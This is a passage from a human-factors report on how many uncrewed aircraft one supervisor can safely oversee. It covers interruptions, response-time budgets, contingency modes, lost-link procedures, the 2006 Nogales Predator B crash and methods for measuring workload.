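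The researchers vary how often interruptions occur and how long they last, and one set of recordings has no interruptions. Three times in each trial, participants answer questions about the aircraft, such as their altitude, heading and next sector. The researchers expect longer and more frequent interruptions to reduce awareness more, and they expect awareness to be lower with four aircraft than with two. They also expect people who understand the operation well to lose less awareness, because those people can infer what an aircraft probably did during an interruption.

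When Chancey and Politowicz presented the study in October 2024, eight of the planned 30 participants had taken part. They had calculated that they needed about 25 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference in awareness, so any findings were too preliminary to confirm or refute the predictions.

Earlier experiments give mixed results on whether interruptions reduce awareness of the situation. In a 2014 study by Gartenberg and colleagues, students watched one, two or three videos of vehicles, and half of the students were interrupted. The interrupted group understood the situation less well but was not significantly worse at remembering basic facts about it. Several single-task experiments found that interruptions reduced awareness. In a multi-vehicle experiment by Cummings, however, experts who paid more attention to a chat window performed worse at their main task but did not score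 significantly lower on awareness.

DRACO should help show whether the loss grows with the length of the interruption. A designer would need to know this before deciding which messages may interrupt a supervisor. It will not give response times, because participants watch recordings and cannot command the aircraft. A test of the complete response would have to present a real conflict after an interruption and measure how long the supervisor took to resolve it.

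### Slow responses after quiet periods

An idle supervisor may not respond fastest, even though queueing theory alone would predict that it does, since no alert has to wait. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this loss of attention over time the vigilance decrement.

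Mary Cummings later led a four-hour experiment that was closer to remote supervision. Participants oversaw a group of simulated unmanned vehicles that needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and were distracted for almost half the session. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session but scored almost as well as the best, because he checked the screen at regular intervals.

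The two experiments suggest different remedies. Mackworth's signals were faint and silent, so volunteers who looked away missed them. A loud alert would have brought their attention back. Cummings's participants could safely look away as long as they checked back often enough, which works when the operator has minutes to respond but not when a threat develops in seconds. In either case, a quiet hour is most dangerous when the system relies on the supervisor to spot something without an alert.

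A loud alert helps supervisors notice a problem, but regaining situation awareness may still take them longer after a quiet hour. Supervisors who have not been following the traffic have to work out the whole situation, whereas NASA's busy pilots usually had a recent picture of each drone in mind. Chancey and Politowicz point out that boredom and complacency can reduce situation awareness when workload is low, and that it can also decline when workload is high.

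Saephan and Sadler cite research suggesting that performance also worsens when people are busy less than 40% of the time. In their own model, a supervisor with four air taxis spends only 28% of the time on calls, so by that standard four aircraft are too few. The lower limit has the same weaknesses as the upper one, and adding aircraft just to keep a supervisor alert would be unwise, because they would fill the quiet periods with routine work but also add to the workload in an emergency.

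Delivery drones may expose supervisors to both problems in the same week. Wing's pilots felt hardly any workload, and in the earlier worked example, a supervisor with ten aircraft would face a real danger only once in 12 or 13 shifts. That supervisor would have to go from being nearly idle to giving a correct command within seconds, which researchers have hardly tested. Test sessions of 40 minutes or even four hours are too short to reproduce uneventful weeks.

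### When there is not enough time

The whole response, including any wait, has to fit into the time available:

wait + supervisor's response + link delay + manoeuvre ≤ time from alert to hazard

The red alert in DO-365 leaves 25 seconds for the pilot to respond and the drone to get out of the way. With five drones, NASA's pilots took 11.2 seconds on average to send a command after a red alert. Allowing one second for the link, the drone has about 13 seconds to move. A 450-foot climb at 1,000 feet per minute takes 27 seconds, which is too long. Most pilots turned instead, and they combined a turn with a climb or descent more often after red alerts than after yellow ones.

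If the supervisor is already occupied, a wait of just 15 seconds would leave the same drone no time to manoeuvre before it was no longer well clear of the other aircraft.

Supervisors of small drones can have even less time. At UPS Flight Forward, they may have only about 12 seconds to respond to a red alert, and NASA's pilots needed 8.6 seconds when they had only one drone to fly. UPS's supervisors might be faster because they choose from four prepared commands and don't have to call a controller, and the yellow caution should give them some warning. But a supervisor who was busy with another drone when the red alert sounded could easily use up the 12 seconds before sending a command.

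A safety analysis should use the proportion of responses that arrive in time rather than the average response time, which makes the margin look safer than it is. If the average equals the time available, a large share of responses will come too late. The proportion should include responses by slow supervisors and those that had to wait for another task. If the supervisor acts in time in nine conflicts out of ten, human intervention prevents at most nine tenths of the accidents that would otherwise happen, however good the training or the display.

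When a person has too little time to respond, the aircraft has to act by itself. An organization that still assigns a person to intervene must show that the operation is safe without that intervention. About 70% of the pilots in NASA's test said they would be comfortable with automatic avoidance of threats that needed immediate action, especially during another emergency. With those threats handled automatically, supervisors could concentrate on decisions they have minutes to make, such as whether to stop launches before a storm.

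With automatic avoidance, the supervisor's command may arrive after the aircraft has started to manoeuvre. If the aircraft is turning left and the late command tells it to turn right, either the manoeuvre or the command has to take priority. Experts at a 2018 NASA workshop said research was needed on whether to lock the remote pilot out during an automatic avoidance manoeuvre and, if so, how to tell the pilot. Rorie and colleagues report that the workshop also identified a need for research on how the aircraft should return to its course afterwards. Two of the three losses of separation in NASA's test happened when a pilot turned back towards the original course too early.

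## How contingency modes create work at the wrong moment

A contingency mode lets an aircraft react to a fault without waiting for a busy supervisor, but most modes determine only the next few minutes of the flight. Somebody still has to check where the aircraft is going, tell the people affected and retrieve it afterwards. This work comes just after a fault, when the supervisor may also be trying to find out what went wrong.

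### What each mode leaves to the supervisor

Names and details differ between companies, but most modes are versions of these six:

| Mode | Typical trigger | What the aircraft does alone | What the supervisor still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Lost link, or a blocked route or landing site | Hovers or circles | Choose the next step before the battery or fuel runs low |
| Return | Lost link, a low battery or worsening weather | Flies back to its base | Check the route for closures and traffic, and make sure a pad is free |
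| Divert | A closed or unreachable destination | Flies to another landing site | Confirm that the site is clear, warn the people there and arrange collection |
| Land at once | A failing motor or battery | Comes down at a nearby spot | Judge whether anyone is in danger and send someone |
| Parachute or flight termination | Loss of control | Stops its motors and comes down, under a parachute if it has one | Locate the aircraft, call for help if necessary and report the accident |
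| Fleet-wide pause | Bad weather, a network fault or an airspace closure | Stays on the ground, or stops where it is in the air | Decide what each aircraft should do, then restart the service |

Holding, seemingly the mildest mode, sets a deadline because a hovering drone keeps draining its battery. A supervisor who forgets about the drone has only postponed the problem. Forgetting is a real risk, since NASA's pilots with five drones let each one circle for more than three minutes too long even when nothing had failed.

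The supervisor needs to check a return or diversion early, while there is still time to change the route. Most of the work from an emergency landing or parachute descent comes afterwards. The descent may last less than a minute, but the supervisor then has to find out what the drone hit and get a colleague to the drone.

How a fleet-wide pause affects the supervisor's workload depends on what it stops. Wing's pause stops new launches, so the workload falls as the drones already flying finish their deliveries. Skydio's pause makes every airborne drone hover. That is safer if the airspace ahead has just closed, but the supervisor must then decide what to do with each drone.

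When a drone enters a contingency mode, its operator may also need to notify other operators. Where several companies share low-altitude airspace, each files the block of airspace its drone will occupy and the times it will be there. A drone in a contingency mode may leave that block. *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations* (Smith, Sadler and colleagues, 2021) describes NASA's concept for this traffic, under which an operator who cannot correct the problem must tell the other affected operators as soon as practical and follow a predictable plan.

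### A lost link, step by step

Suppose a cargo aircraft under instrument flight rules loses its command link shortly after take-off:

1. The link drops. The aircraft keeps to its flight plan for a set time, in case the signal comes back.
2. When the time runs out, the aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400. The new code shows controllers that nobody on the ground can command it.
3. The aircraft begins the lost-link route stored on board.
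4. The supervisor tells the controller which route that is and how long the fuel will last.
5. The controller keeps other traffic away from the route.
6. The aircraft lands by itself, or the link returns and the supervisor takes over again.

Between the second step and the last, the supervisor cannot turn the aircraft, change its altitude or carry out the controller's instructions, so the controller has to move the other traffic. On some systems the supervisor's voice radio runs through the aircraft, so losing the link can cut off the radio too, leaving only the telephone.

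The supervisor also cannot correct an outdated route once the link is lost. A lost-link route may be safe when loaded but dangerous an hour later because the wind has changed or the landing site has closed. Keeping routes current is routine work before anything fails, and a supervisor with ten aircraft has ten routes to update.

If the link returns halfway through the contingency plan, the supervisor must decide whether to take over. Taking over means working out where the aircraft is in its plan, what traffic the controller has moved out of its way, and whether a new command would surprise anyone. Letting the aircraft finish may be simpler, particularly for a supervisor who has two other aircraft to watch.

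### The FAA's test of published routes

The fourth step takes less time if the controller already knows the route. The FAA therefore tested printing lost-link routes on the departure and arrival charts that controllers and pilots already use. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019) had ten controllers work in pairs, one handling departures and the other arrivals, on a simplified version of the airspace around Oakland, California. Uncrewed aircraft made up between 10% and 20% of the traffic.

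A note on each chart gave the route that an uncrewed aircraft would follow without its link. An aircraft that lost its link just after leaving Oakland, for example, would carry on to a fixed point, turn back to join an arrival route and land automatically. Each pair worked through 12 half-hour scenarios with a lost link and three without. At the end, the controllers ranked the procedures from easiest (1) to hardest (7):

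| What the aircraft did | Median rank | Effect on traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its link | 1 | – |
| Continued its arrival and landed | 2.5 | Little different from normal |
| Returned after take-off without holding | 3 | Eight losses of separation |
| Circled once, then returned | 4 | Five losses of separation |
| Diverted from cruise to nearby Hayward | 5 | Little measurable effect |
| Two aircraft lost their links at overlapping times | 5 | Five losses of separation that involved an uncrewed aircraft, against two in each of the other arrival tests |
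| Landed against the flow of traffic | 7 | Departures fell from about 27 to 20 per half hour |

In the hardest case, the wind shifted after the link failed. The airport reversed the direction of its landings and take-offs, but the aircraft continued the approach in its stored plan. Controllers held departures until it landed. Even a supervisor who foresaw this conflict could have been unable to prevent it.

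The single turn before returning was supposed to give controllers time to prepare. With the turn, there were fewer losses of separation, and the typical loss lasted 140 seconds instead of 218, but controllers ranked that version as slightly harder. The losses were too few for a statistical test, and Thompson and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either version. They recommend that each airport choose one and keep to it.

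All ten controllers said published charts were a workable way to communicate lost-link routes, but they hardly used them. The voice radio kept working in every scenario, so controllers asked the pilot what the aircraft would do. The simulation therefore gives good evidence about which routes disrupt traffic, but much less about whether printing a route removes the need to explain it.

It also leaves out the supervisor's side of those conversations. Controllers reported an average workload of 5.2 on a ten-point scale just after a lost-link aircraft entered their sector, compared with 3.9 at other times, but nobody measured the workload of the pilots who answered their questions. When a supervisor has three air taxis and one loses its link, each question about that aircraft takes time from the two that can still respond to commands.

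NASA asked 13 experts about remotely piloted cargo aircraft, and both pilots and retired controllers considered predictability one of the most important requirements (Wolter, Davikoff and Rorie, 2023, *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles (PAAV) Tabletop 4 Final Report*). The experts also thought that one pilot could handle fewer aircraft as situations became more complex. These are opinions from a discussion, but they fit the FAA's result that controllers coped best when the aircraft did what they would have expected anyway.

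### When one cause affects many aircraft

The queueing estimates in the previous section assumed that aircraft need help independently of one another, but weather, network faults and airspace closures can affect several aircraft at once.

Suppose each of ten drones loses its own link for one minute in every 100 flight hours. If the dropouts are independent, two drones will be without a link at the same time for about one minute in 800,000. With ten drones in the air for 12 hours a day, that is about a minute of overlap every three years. But a single failure of the mobile network would cut off all ten at once. A company that tests its supervisors with the more common case of one failed drone at a time has not tested the case most likely to overwhelm them.

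An airspace closure has the same effect. Imagine that the authorities close a block of airspace above a fire, with six of a supervisor's drones on the way into it. Each drone will reach the edge in 180 seconds, and each new route takes the supervisor 40 seconds:

| Drone | Supervisor starts the reroute after | Supervisor sends the new route after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 40 seconds | In time |
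| 2 | 40 seconds | 80 seconds | In time |
| 3 | 80 seconds | 120 seconds | In time |
| 4 | 120 seconds | 160 seconds | In time |
| 5 | 160 seconds | 200 seconds | 20 seconds late |
| 6 | 200 seconds | 240 seconds | 60 seconds late |

The six reroutes take four minutes in all, less than 7% of an hour. If workload were averaged over that hour, the supervisor would appear to have almost nothing to do. Yet the sixth drone waits 200 seconds before the supervisor turns to it, and it had only 180 seconds before entering the closed airspace. The fifth drone also enters, because the supervisor starts its reroute in time but does not finish it in time.

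If six such tasks arrived at random during an hour, the simple queueing formula would give a mean wait of about three seconds. When they arrive together, the mean wait is 100 seconds, even though the supervisor's skill and the amount of work are the same.

A larger fleet makes the burst of work longer without raising the supervisor's average workload for the hour by much. With 12 drones heading for the closure, the supervisor is busy for 13% of the hour, but the last drone waits more than seven minutes. To reroute all six drones in the original example in time, the supervisor would have to finish each reroute in 30 seconds and lose no time switching between drones, reading messages about the closure or answering a colleague.

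### NASA's airspace closures

NASA and Uber designed a delivery operation with this problem in mind. In the study by Smith and colleagues, ten people with experience of crewed or uncrewed flight imagined supervising nine food-delivery drones over San Diego. The researchers took them through four scenarios on slides:

| Scenario | Drones affected | Steps in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Routine deliveries | 0 | 3 |
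| One battery fails | 1 | 5 |
| Part of the airspace closes | 4 | 4 |
| Part of the airspace closes and a battery fails | 5 | 8 |

The drone with the failed battery switched to a backup automatically. For the closure, the supervisor could change a drone's route, move individual points on it or send the drone home. The closure affected four drones but involved fewer steps than the single battery failure, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a scenario would be under time pressure. The walkthrough could not measure that pressure because the participants went through the slides without hurry.

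Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) did put pilots under time pressure in a later experiment, *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*. They closed airspace without warning so that several drones needed new routes at the same time. They varied how many drones each closure affected and whether the pilots had automated help or rerouted the drones by hand.

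With automated help, pilots responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported significantly less workload. They were no better at keeping drones out of the closed airspace, because nearly everyone managed that in every condition. The closures evidently left enough time to reroute by hand. In the six-drone example above, there would not be enough time, and whether the last two drones stayed out would depend on having a faster method. The study shows that automation saves supervisors time, but it did not test how much automation improves safety when time is short.

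Some of the new routes ran into high ground. Pilots normally sent each drone one new route when they only had to avoid the closure, but they had to send several when terrain was also in the way. In the six-drone example, an extra 20 seconds per drone would mean that only the first three got their new routes in time.

The pandemic kept participants out of the laboratory, so they gave spoken commands to a researcher, who worked the controls. Speaking each command probably slowed them down, although they didn't have to find the right button. The response times are therefore more useful for comparing the two levels of automation than for predicting how long a supervisor at a real workstation would take to respond.

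### Failures with one drone per person

An operator's workload need not rise when a drone fails, if the aircraft handles most of the response itself and the operator has no other aircraft to supervise. Petty and Ghatas, in *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight Multi Operator*, describe a NASA simulation under these conditions, called MOTA (Multi Operator Technology Assessment). Ten trained NASA staff took part in two groups of five. The members of each group worked from two control rooms, and each supervised one drone while the others' drones flew nearby.

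The drones carried two programs for emergencies. Safe2Ditch flies a drone to a nearby landing spot. ICAROUS detects traffic and climbs or descends to avoid it. NASA had just improved ICAROUS so that a drone ordered home would go around a no-fly zone. Before that, the drone would have flown straight through the zone, so someone had to make sure the direct path home stayed clear.

After each 40-minute scenario, participants rated their workload and their own performance from 1 to 10:

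| Scenario | Mental demand | Time pressure | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes, no failures | 3.85 | 3.46 | 7.69 |
| Overlapping routes, no failures | 4.08 | 3.75 | 7.20 |
| One drone makes an emergency landing | 3.97 | 3.74 | 7.50 |
| One drone returns home at once | 3.95 | 3.49 | 7.57 |
| Both failures together | 3.81 | 3.51 | 7.68 |

Petty and Ghatas write that workload rose slightly and performance fell slightly as the scenarios became more complex, but their figures don't show this trend. Participants found the scenario with overlapping routes most demanding, though nothing failed in it, and rated the double failure lowest for mental demand.

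Practice may explain this, since participants met the same scenarios in the same order on each of four days and knew that the double failure came last. The averages also cover all five people in each group, although only one or two of them had a failing drone, so one person's hard few minutes could have little effect on the average. Petty and Ghatas treat the results as exploratory, and the ratings are not evidence that one supervisor could handle five drones through the same failures.

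Participants said that warnings from the shared traffic service got in the way of the controls, so they acknowledged them quickly, with little time to read them. They also wanted to see where Safe2Ditch was taking the drone and which aircraft ICAROUS was avoiding. A supervisor who doesn't know the landing site cannot check it or warn anyone nearby.

One drone's failure also affected another drone's flight. When the first drone headed for its emergency landing site, it crossed a colleague's route, and ICAROUS had to change the altitude of the colleague's drone. If one person had been supervising both, a single fault would have left them with two aircraft off their planned paths. The software also needed watching, since some drones skipped points on the way home or flew into the edge of a no-fly zone.

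### The Nogales crash

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed in the desert near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. US Customs and Border Protection used the drone to watch the Mexican border, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilot had accidentally shut down the engine and then put the drone into a lost-link mode that could not prevent the crash.

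The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one where the pilot flew the aircraft and one where a Border Patrol agent operated the camera. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a lever that had a different function on each. On the pilot's console, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut off the fuel. On the camera console, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and the lever normally stayed there.

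Before take-off, the flying console had failed to connect to the aircraft. A technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, and the problem seemed to go away. The station's log recorded 16 console lockups since December. In the months before the crash, staff had come to treat them as routine and cleared them by switching the power off and on.

After the pilot began his second turn at the controls at 03:00, a screen went blank and came back frozen. He decided to fly from the camera console. The checklist told him to match the positions of the levers first, with a second person at the other console. He later said that he was in a hurry. He did not use the checklist or ask the technician beside him to help with it, and the camera console's lever was still in the middle. The records show what followed:

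| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the "stop" position, which cuts off the fuel |
| 03:33:01 | An engine failure warning appears on the lower display |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data and video from the drone |
| 03:39:45 | The air traffic controller loses the drone's transponder signal |
| 03:40 | The pilot tells the control centre that he has lost the link |
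| About 03:50 | The drone hits the ground |

The warning appeared within four seconds, but neither man understood what had happened. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, gives several reasons. The same tone sounded for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had dropped. The upper display at the camera console did not show the engine readings that a pilot would normally see there. The lower display showed the engine warning among other highlighted warnings, in no order of urgency.

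The pilot saw that the drone was losing height and did not know why. According to the technician, he thought the second console had frozen too. They switched off the ground transmitter to start the lost-link plan, under which the drone was programmed to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set route until someone restored contact.

Without engine power, the drone could not climb, and it glided down until the terrain blocked the radio signal. To save its battery, it had also shut down the transponder that reported its altitude to controllers and its satellite link, the only other means of controlling it. Its automatic ignition worked only when the satellite link was on. An instructor arrived from a building across the ramp and noticed the position of the levers, but by then nobody could send the drone commands.

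The second console had not frozen, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine from it if he had recognised the failure quickly. Two years earlier, a Coast Guard crew had cut off the fuel to a very similar aircraft's engine when changing positions, and had restarted it. The lost-link mode suited a healthy aircraft that nobody could command, but the Nogales crew had a failed engine and a link through which they could have restarted it, until they switched off the transmitter.

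The plan had other faults that this flight only partly exposed. A different pilot had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet at the start of the mission. Nobody increased it when the drone moved to the border, where it had permission to fly between 14,000 and 16,000 feet. A contractor had chosen the points on the route from satellite pictures on the internet, some up to three years old, and nobody had used another method to check that the points avoided populated areas. The plan also didn't include a landing, so if the link never came back, the drone would circle until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route.

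The permit for the flight required the pilot to give controllers seven pieces of information immediately after a lost link, including the drone's last position, its remaining fuel and the route it would follow. He reported the lost link, but he and the controllers never discussed the route. The controllers expected the drone to follow the same path as in earlier lost links, at 15,000 feet, but it was gliding down through airspace that other aircraft could use. Controllers blocked the airspace from 15,000 feet to the ground, but neither they nor the pilot declared an emergency, which would have alerted other controllers and pilots.

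The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station. The border agency had allowed him to fly this type of aircraft only with an instructor present. The board also blamed the unresolved lockups, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and weak oversight by the agency.

The board made 22 recommendations, 17 of them to the border agency. It called for distinct visual and audible warnings for critical faults, such as an engine failure or a frozen console, ranked by urgency. It wanted lost-link routes to limit the danger to people on the ground, improve the chance of regaining contact and, failing that, lead to a safe place to crash. Pilots were to learn what the aircraft would do on those routes and practise emergencies. The board also asked for a transponder that kept working without the engine, a way to restart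 the engine after losing the direct radio link, and a backup pilot nearby.

The NTSB's reason for the backup pilot was that one person may cope well with routine flights but can quickly become overloaded in an emergency. The Nogales pilot had one aircraft to look after and a technician in the room.

### The hardest cases with the least practice

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave a person the rest, which tends to be rare and difficult. Because the automation does the everyday work, the person gets little practice and their skills decline. When the automation cannot handle a situation, the person also has to take over a system whose recent behaviour they have not been following.

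Bainbridge added that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She concluded that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs help, may require the greatest investment in training.

The Nogales crash supports part of this argument. The pilot had to diagnose an engine failure at night, at a console he did not normally fly from. He had 519 hours on an earlier Predator without this lever, but only 27 on the Predator B, five of them in training. The NTSB found no record that anyone had trained him to switch consoles. He had never had much chance to acquire the skill, so it had not faded through disuse. A better design would have helped regardless of his training. After the crash, engineers proposed blocking the switch between consoles whenever the lever positions did not match.

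The usual reply to Bainbridge is that a well-designed contingency mode puts the aircraft in a safe state before handing over the hard case, so the person can work out what to do without rushing. Bainbridge recognised this possibility, and wrote that a plant should shut down automatically if it is simple and cheap to do so. She saw greater difficulty with processes that someone has to keep stable instead, and gave an aircraft in flight as an example.

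Hovering is the closest a drone can come to shutting down in flight, and it helps. In the six-drone example, suppose the supervisor can first spend ten seconds on a single command that makes every drone hover. All six stop short of the closed airspace. The reroutes then take 240 seconds, so the last drone gets its new route after 250 seconds. If each drone can hover for five minutes and still reach a landing site, nothing goes wrong.

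With eight drones, the last one would wait 330 seconds, 30 seconds longer than its battery allows. Holding has replaced one shared deadline with another, since the drones' batteries all run down together. Each drone also needs a next step it can take without a command, such as flying to a free landing site when its battery reaches a set level. Then, if the supervisor is slow, the company loses some deliveries but no one is endangered.

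Time also helps little if the supervisor cannot tell what the aircraft is doing. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A delivery drone halfway through a 20-minute flight is unlikely to have enough battery to wait that long, so the supervisor's display has to provide the same understanding in seconds.

The reply is weaker for air taxis. An air taxi holding near an airport occupies airspace that a controller wants for other traffic. Its supervisor would have to talk to that controller, find a vertiport with a free pad and monitor the battery, when the mode was supposed to give the supervisor more time.

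## How programmes measure workload, alerts and response

Before a company gives a supervisor another drone, it needs to know whether that person will still notice a problem, understand it and act in time. Test programmes can't observe workload or situation awareness directly, so they estimate them from ratings, questions, extra tasks, body signals and computer models. Control-room logs record what supervisors did.

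### Rating scales

Most programmes use NASA's Task Load Index (TLX). Straight after a task, the supervisor rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 20. Each point counts as five, so the ratings run from 0 to 100. The supervisor then compares the six factors in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a factor is its weight:

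workload score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

An invented supervisor might answer like this:

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Own performance | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 810 / 15, or 54. Some researchers leave out the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 39, so two programmes can get very different scores from the same answers. The performance rating is also easy to get wrong, because higher numbers mean worse performance. *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023) reprints the form from an FAA-funded test programme, including its warning that this order has confused people. If the supervisor above entered 80 for performance instead of 20, the weighted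 score would rise from 54 to 62.

No score marks the point where workload becomes unsafe, so programmes compare their scores with those from other jobs. Ljungren uses a 2015 review of more than 1,000 scores, in which the median was 52 for air traffic control and 48 for flying an aircraft. A supervisor who scores 40 feels less burdened than a typical controller, but might still miss a rare fault.

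The Bedford scale, which Wisk used alongside TLX, rates workload from 1 to 10. The supervisor answers up to three questions about whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. They then choose a number based on how much spare capacity they had, with 10 meaning they had to abandon the task. A company adding aircraft needs to know how much spare capacity its supervisors have, but a supervisor who never had to use it can only guess how much there was.

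Both scales usually give one number for a whole session. A supervisor who had 55 quiet minutes and five frantic ones may report a moderate workload, though only those five minutes matter for safety. Asking supervisors to rate the busiest moment separately, and soon after it happens, helps.

### Awareness questions

To test situation awareness, researchers can freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator what was happening. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which tests perception, understanding and prediction. A researcher might ask which drone has the lowest battery, whether it can still finish its delivery, and where it will be in two minutes. Researchers then check the answers against the simulator's record.

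When researchers freeze the simulation and hide the screens to ask questions, they test the supervisor's memory. A supervisor who can find the lowest battery on the screen in two seconds has little reason to memorise it, and may answer wrongly despite doing the job well. Researchers can instead ask questions while the simulation runs and the screens stay visible, and time the answers. But each question adds to the supervisor's work, and a question about batteries may prompt the supervisor to check batteries for the rest of the session.

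The score also needs a guessing baseline, since easy questions can hide lapses, as they did in the Wing study.

### Secondary tasks

A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. While supervising, participants press a button whenever a light comes on. As supervising takes more of their attention, they press the button more slowly, often before their supervision gets worse. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) points out that response times also have a true zero. Two seconds is twice as long as one, but a workload rating of 60 does not necessarily mean twice the load of a rating of 30.

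Participants decide how much attention to give the light. Those who focus on it may neglect the drones, so the test itself can cause the problem it is meant to detect. Researchers can avoid this by timing tasks that are already part of the job. In NASA's detect-and-avoid test, for example, slower replies to chat messages indicated a loss of spare capacity that was not evident in response times to single traffic alerts.

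### Heart, pupils and eyes

Sensors can record continuously without interrupting the supervisor. As effort increases, heart rate tends to rise, heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats) tends to fall, and pupils tend to widen. An eye tracker also records where the supervisor looks and for how long.

The physiological signals used to measure workload all have other causes. Walking across the room raises the heart rate, and pupils respond strongly to light, which makes them hard to interpret when a supervisor sits in front of six bright monitors. An eye tracker can show that a supervisor looked at a drone, but not that they understood what it was doing.

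A signal may also reflect only one kind of work. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) reports that people blinked less during visually demanding tasks. Blink counts correlated with every TLX factor in a target-tracking task, but with none in a communications task. They might therefore miss the large share of an air-taxi supervisor's workload that comes from radio calls.

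Researchers often combine several sensors for this reason. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) used video of participants' faces to detect blinks, a thermal camera to measure the temperature of the nose, forehead and area around the eyes, and skin conductance readings from two fingers. Participants also filled in TLX after each condition. The paper treats the combined record as "ground truth" for a model of workload, but this is justified only if the signals agree with one another or predict how well people perform.

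### Task models

A company can use a task model to estimate workload before it has built anything. In a task-network model such as IMPRINT, an analyst lists each small task, when it starts, how long it lasts and how much seeing, hearing, thinking, speaking or moving it requires. The software simulates the tasks over time and combines the demands of those that overlap.

The model's accuracy depends on the task list and the rule for combining tasks. In the Wing study, simply adding the demands of two crewed aircraft made the prediction far higher than the sensor readings. The prediction can also be too low if the analyst leaves out a task, such as remembering to send a drone back to its route after a conflict. The model is most useful for comparing designs and finding the busiest moments to test with real people.

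### When the measures disagree

Workload ratings, sensor readings and secondary-task results often do not rise and fall together, although they should if workload were a single quantity. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock describe an experiment in which ratings and readings from five kinds of sensor were largely independent of one another. They also report that harder tasks lowered heart rate variability in some studies and raised it in others, so even the direction of a change can give a wrong indication of whether workload rose or fell.

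Workload ratings are also weak predictors of performance. In a set of demanding tasks with between 101 and 342 participants, Matthews and colleagues found that higher workload ratings went with worse performance, as expected, on only four of ten measures. The strongest correlation was −0.35, so workload ratings explained about 12% of the variance in performance on that measure. Participants' ratings of their own performance were reliably linked to measured performance on seven of the ten.

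Workload ratings may diverge from performance because people put in more effort as a task gets harder, which keeps up their performance but makes them feel more loaded. Ratings may also reflect some demands more than others. *The dissociation of subjective measures of mental workload and performance* proposes that every stage of a task affects performance, but that the feeling of workload comes mainly from perceiving and thinking. If that is right, a fiddly command menu could slow a supervisor considerably without raising the rating much.

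The disagreement may also reflect the lack of a shared definition of mental workload. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a study of human-computer interaction research, cites a review that found 68 definitions. In the study's own experiment, TLX and a newer questionnaire showed little sign of measuring the same thing. The experiment used ordinary computer tasks, whereas TLX originated in aviation, so the result is more a reason for caution about the scale than evidence that it fails in a control room.

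When measures conflict, timely and correct responses should count most, because those are what prevent accidents. The other measures help explain the responses and suggest what to test next:

| Ratings or sensors | Responses | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | Spare capacity, or an easy test | Add harder and overlapping events |
| High | Good | The supervisor is coping through effort | Run longer sessions |
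| Low | Poor | Boredom, or a problem the supervisor never noticed | Check eye tracking and alert design |
| High | Poor | Overload | Cut the load and test again |

Averaging the measures into one score would hide these patterns. Comparing each supervisor with their own baseline is safer than comparing supervisors with one another, since Matthews and colleagues found better evidence of agreement within a person than between people. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) similarly warn in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* that different measures may not correspond well for an individual operator. A system that takes aircraft away from a supervisor because of one heart-rate reading could easily misjudge that person's workload.

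### Predicting workload from sensors

Sensors would be more useful if they could warn of overload before it happened. Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, tried to predict workload one, two and four minutes ahead. They used data from 64 people who each supervised one simulated aircraft. Participants walked between two workstations to keep a marker on target, watch gauges, manage fuel and answer radio calls. The workload switched between light, normal and heavy every 7.5 minutes over 52.5 minutes.

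Wearable sensors recorded signals including heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity. Existing software turned these into workload estimates, and a neural network used the recent estimates to predict later ones. The researchers compared its predictions with workload values from an IMPRINT model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two ranked every moment in the same order, and they counted anything above 0.5 as acceptable. These are the results for overall workload:

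| Time ahead | Assuming no change | 30 seconds of history | 2 minutes of history | 4 minutes of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 2 minutes | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 minutes | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

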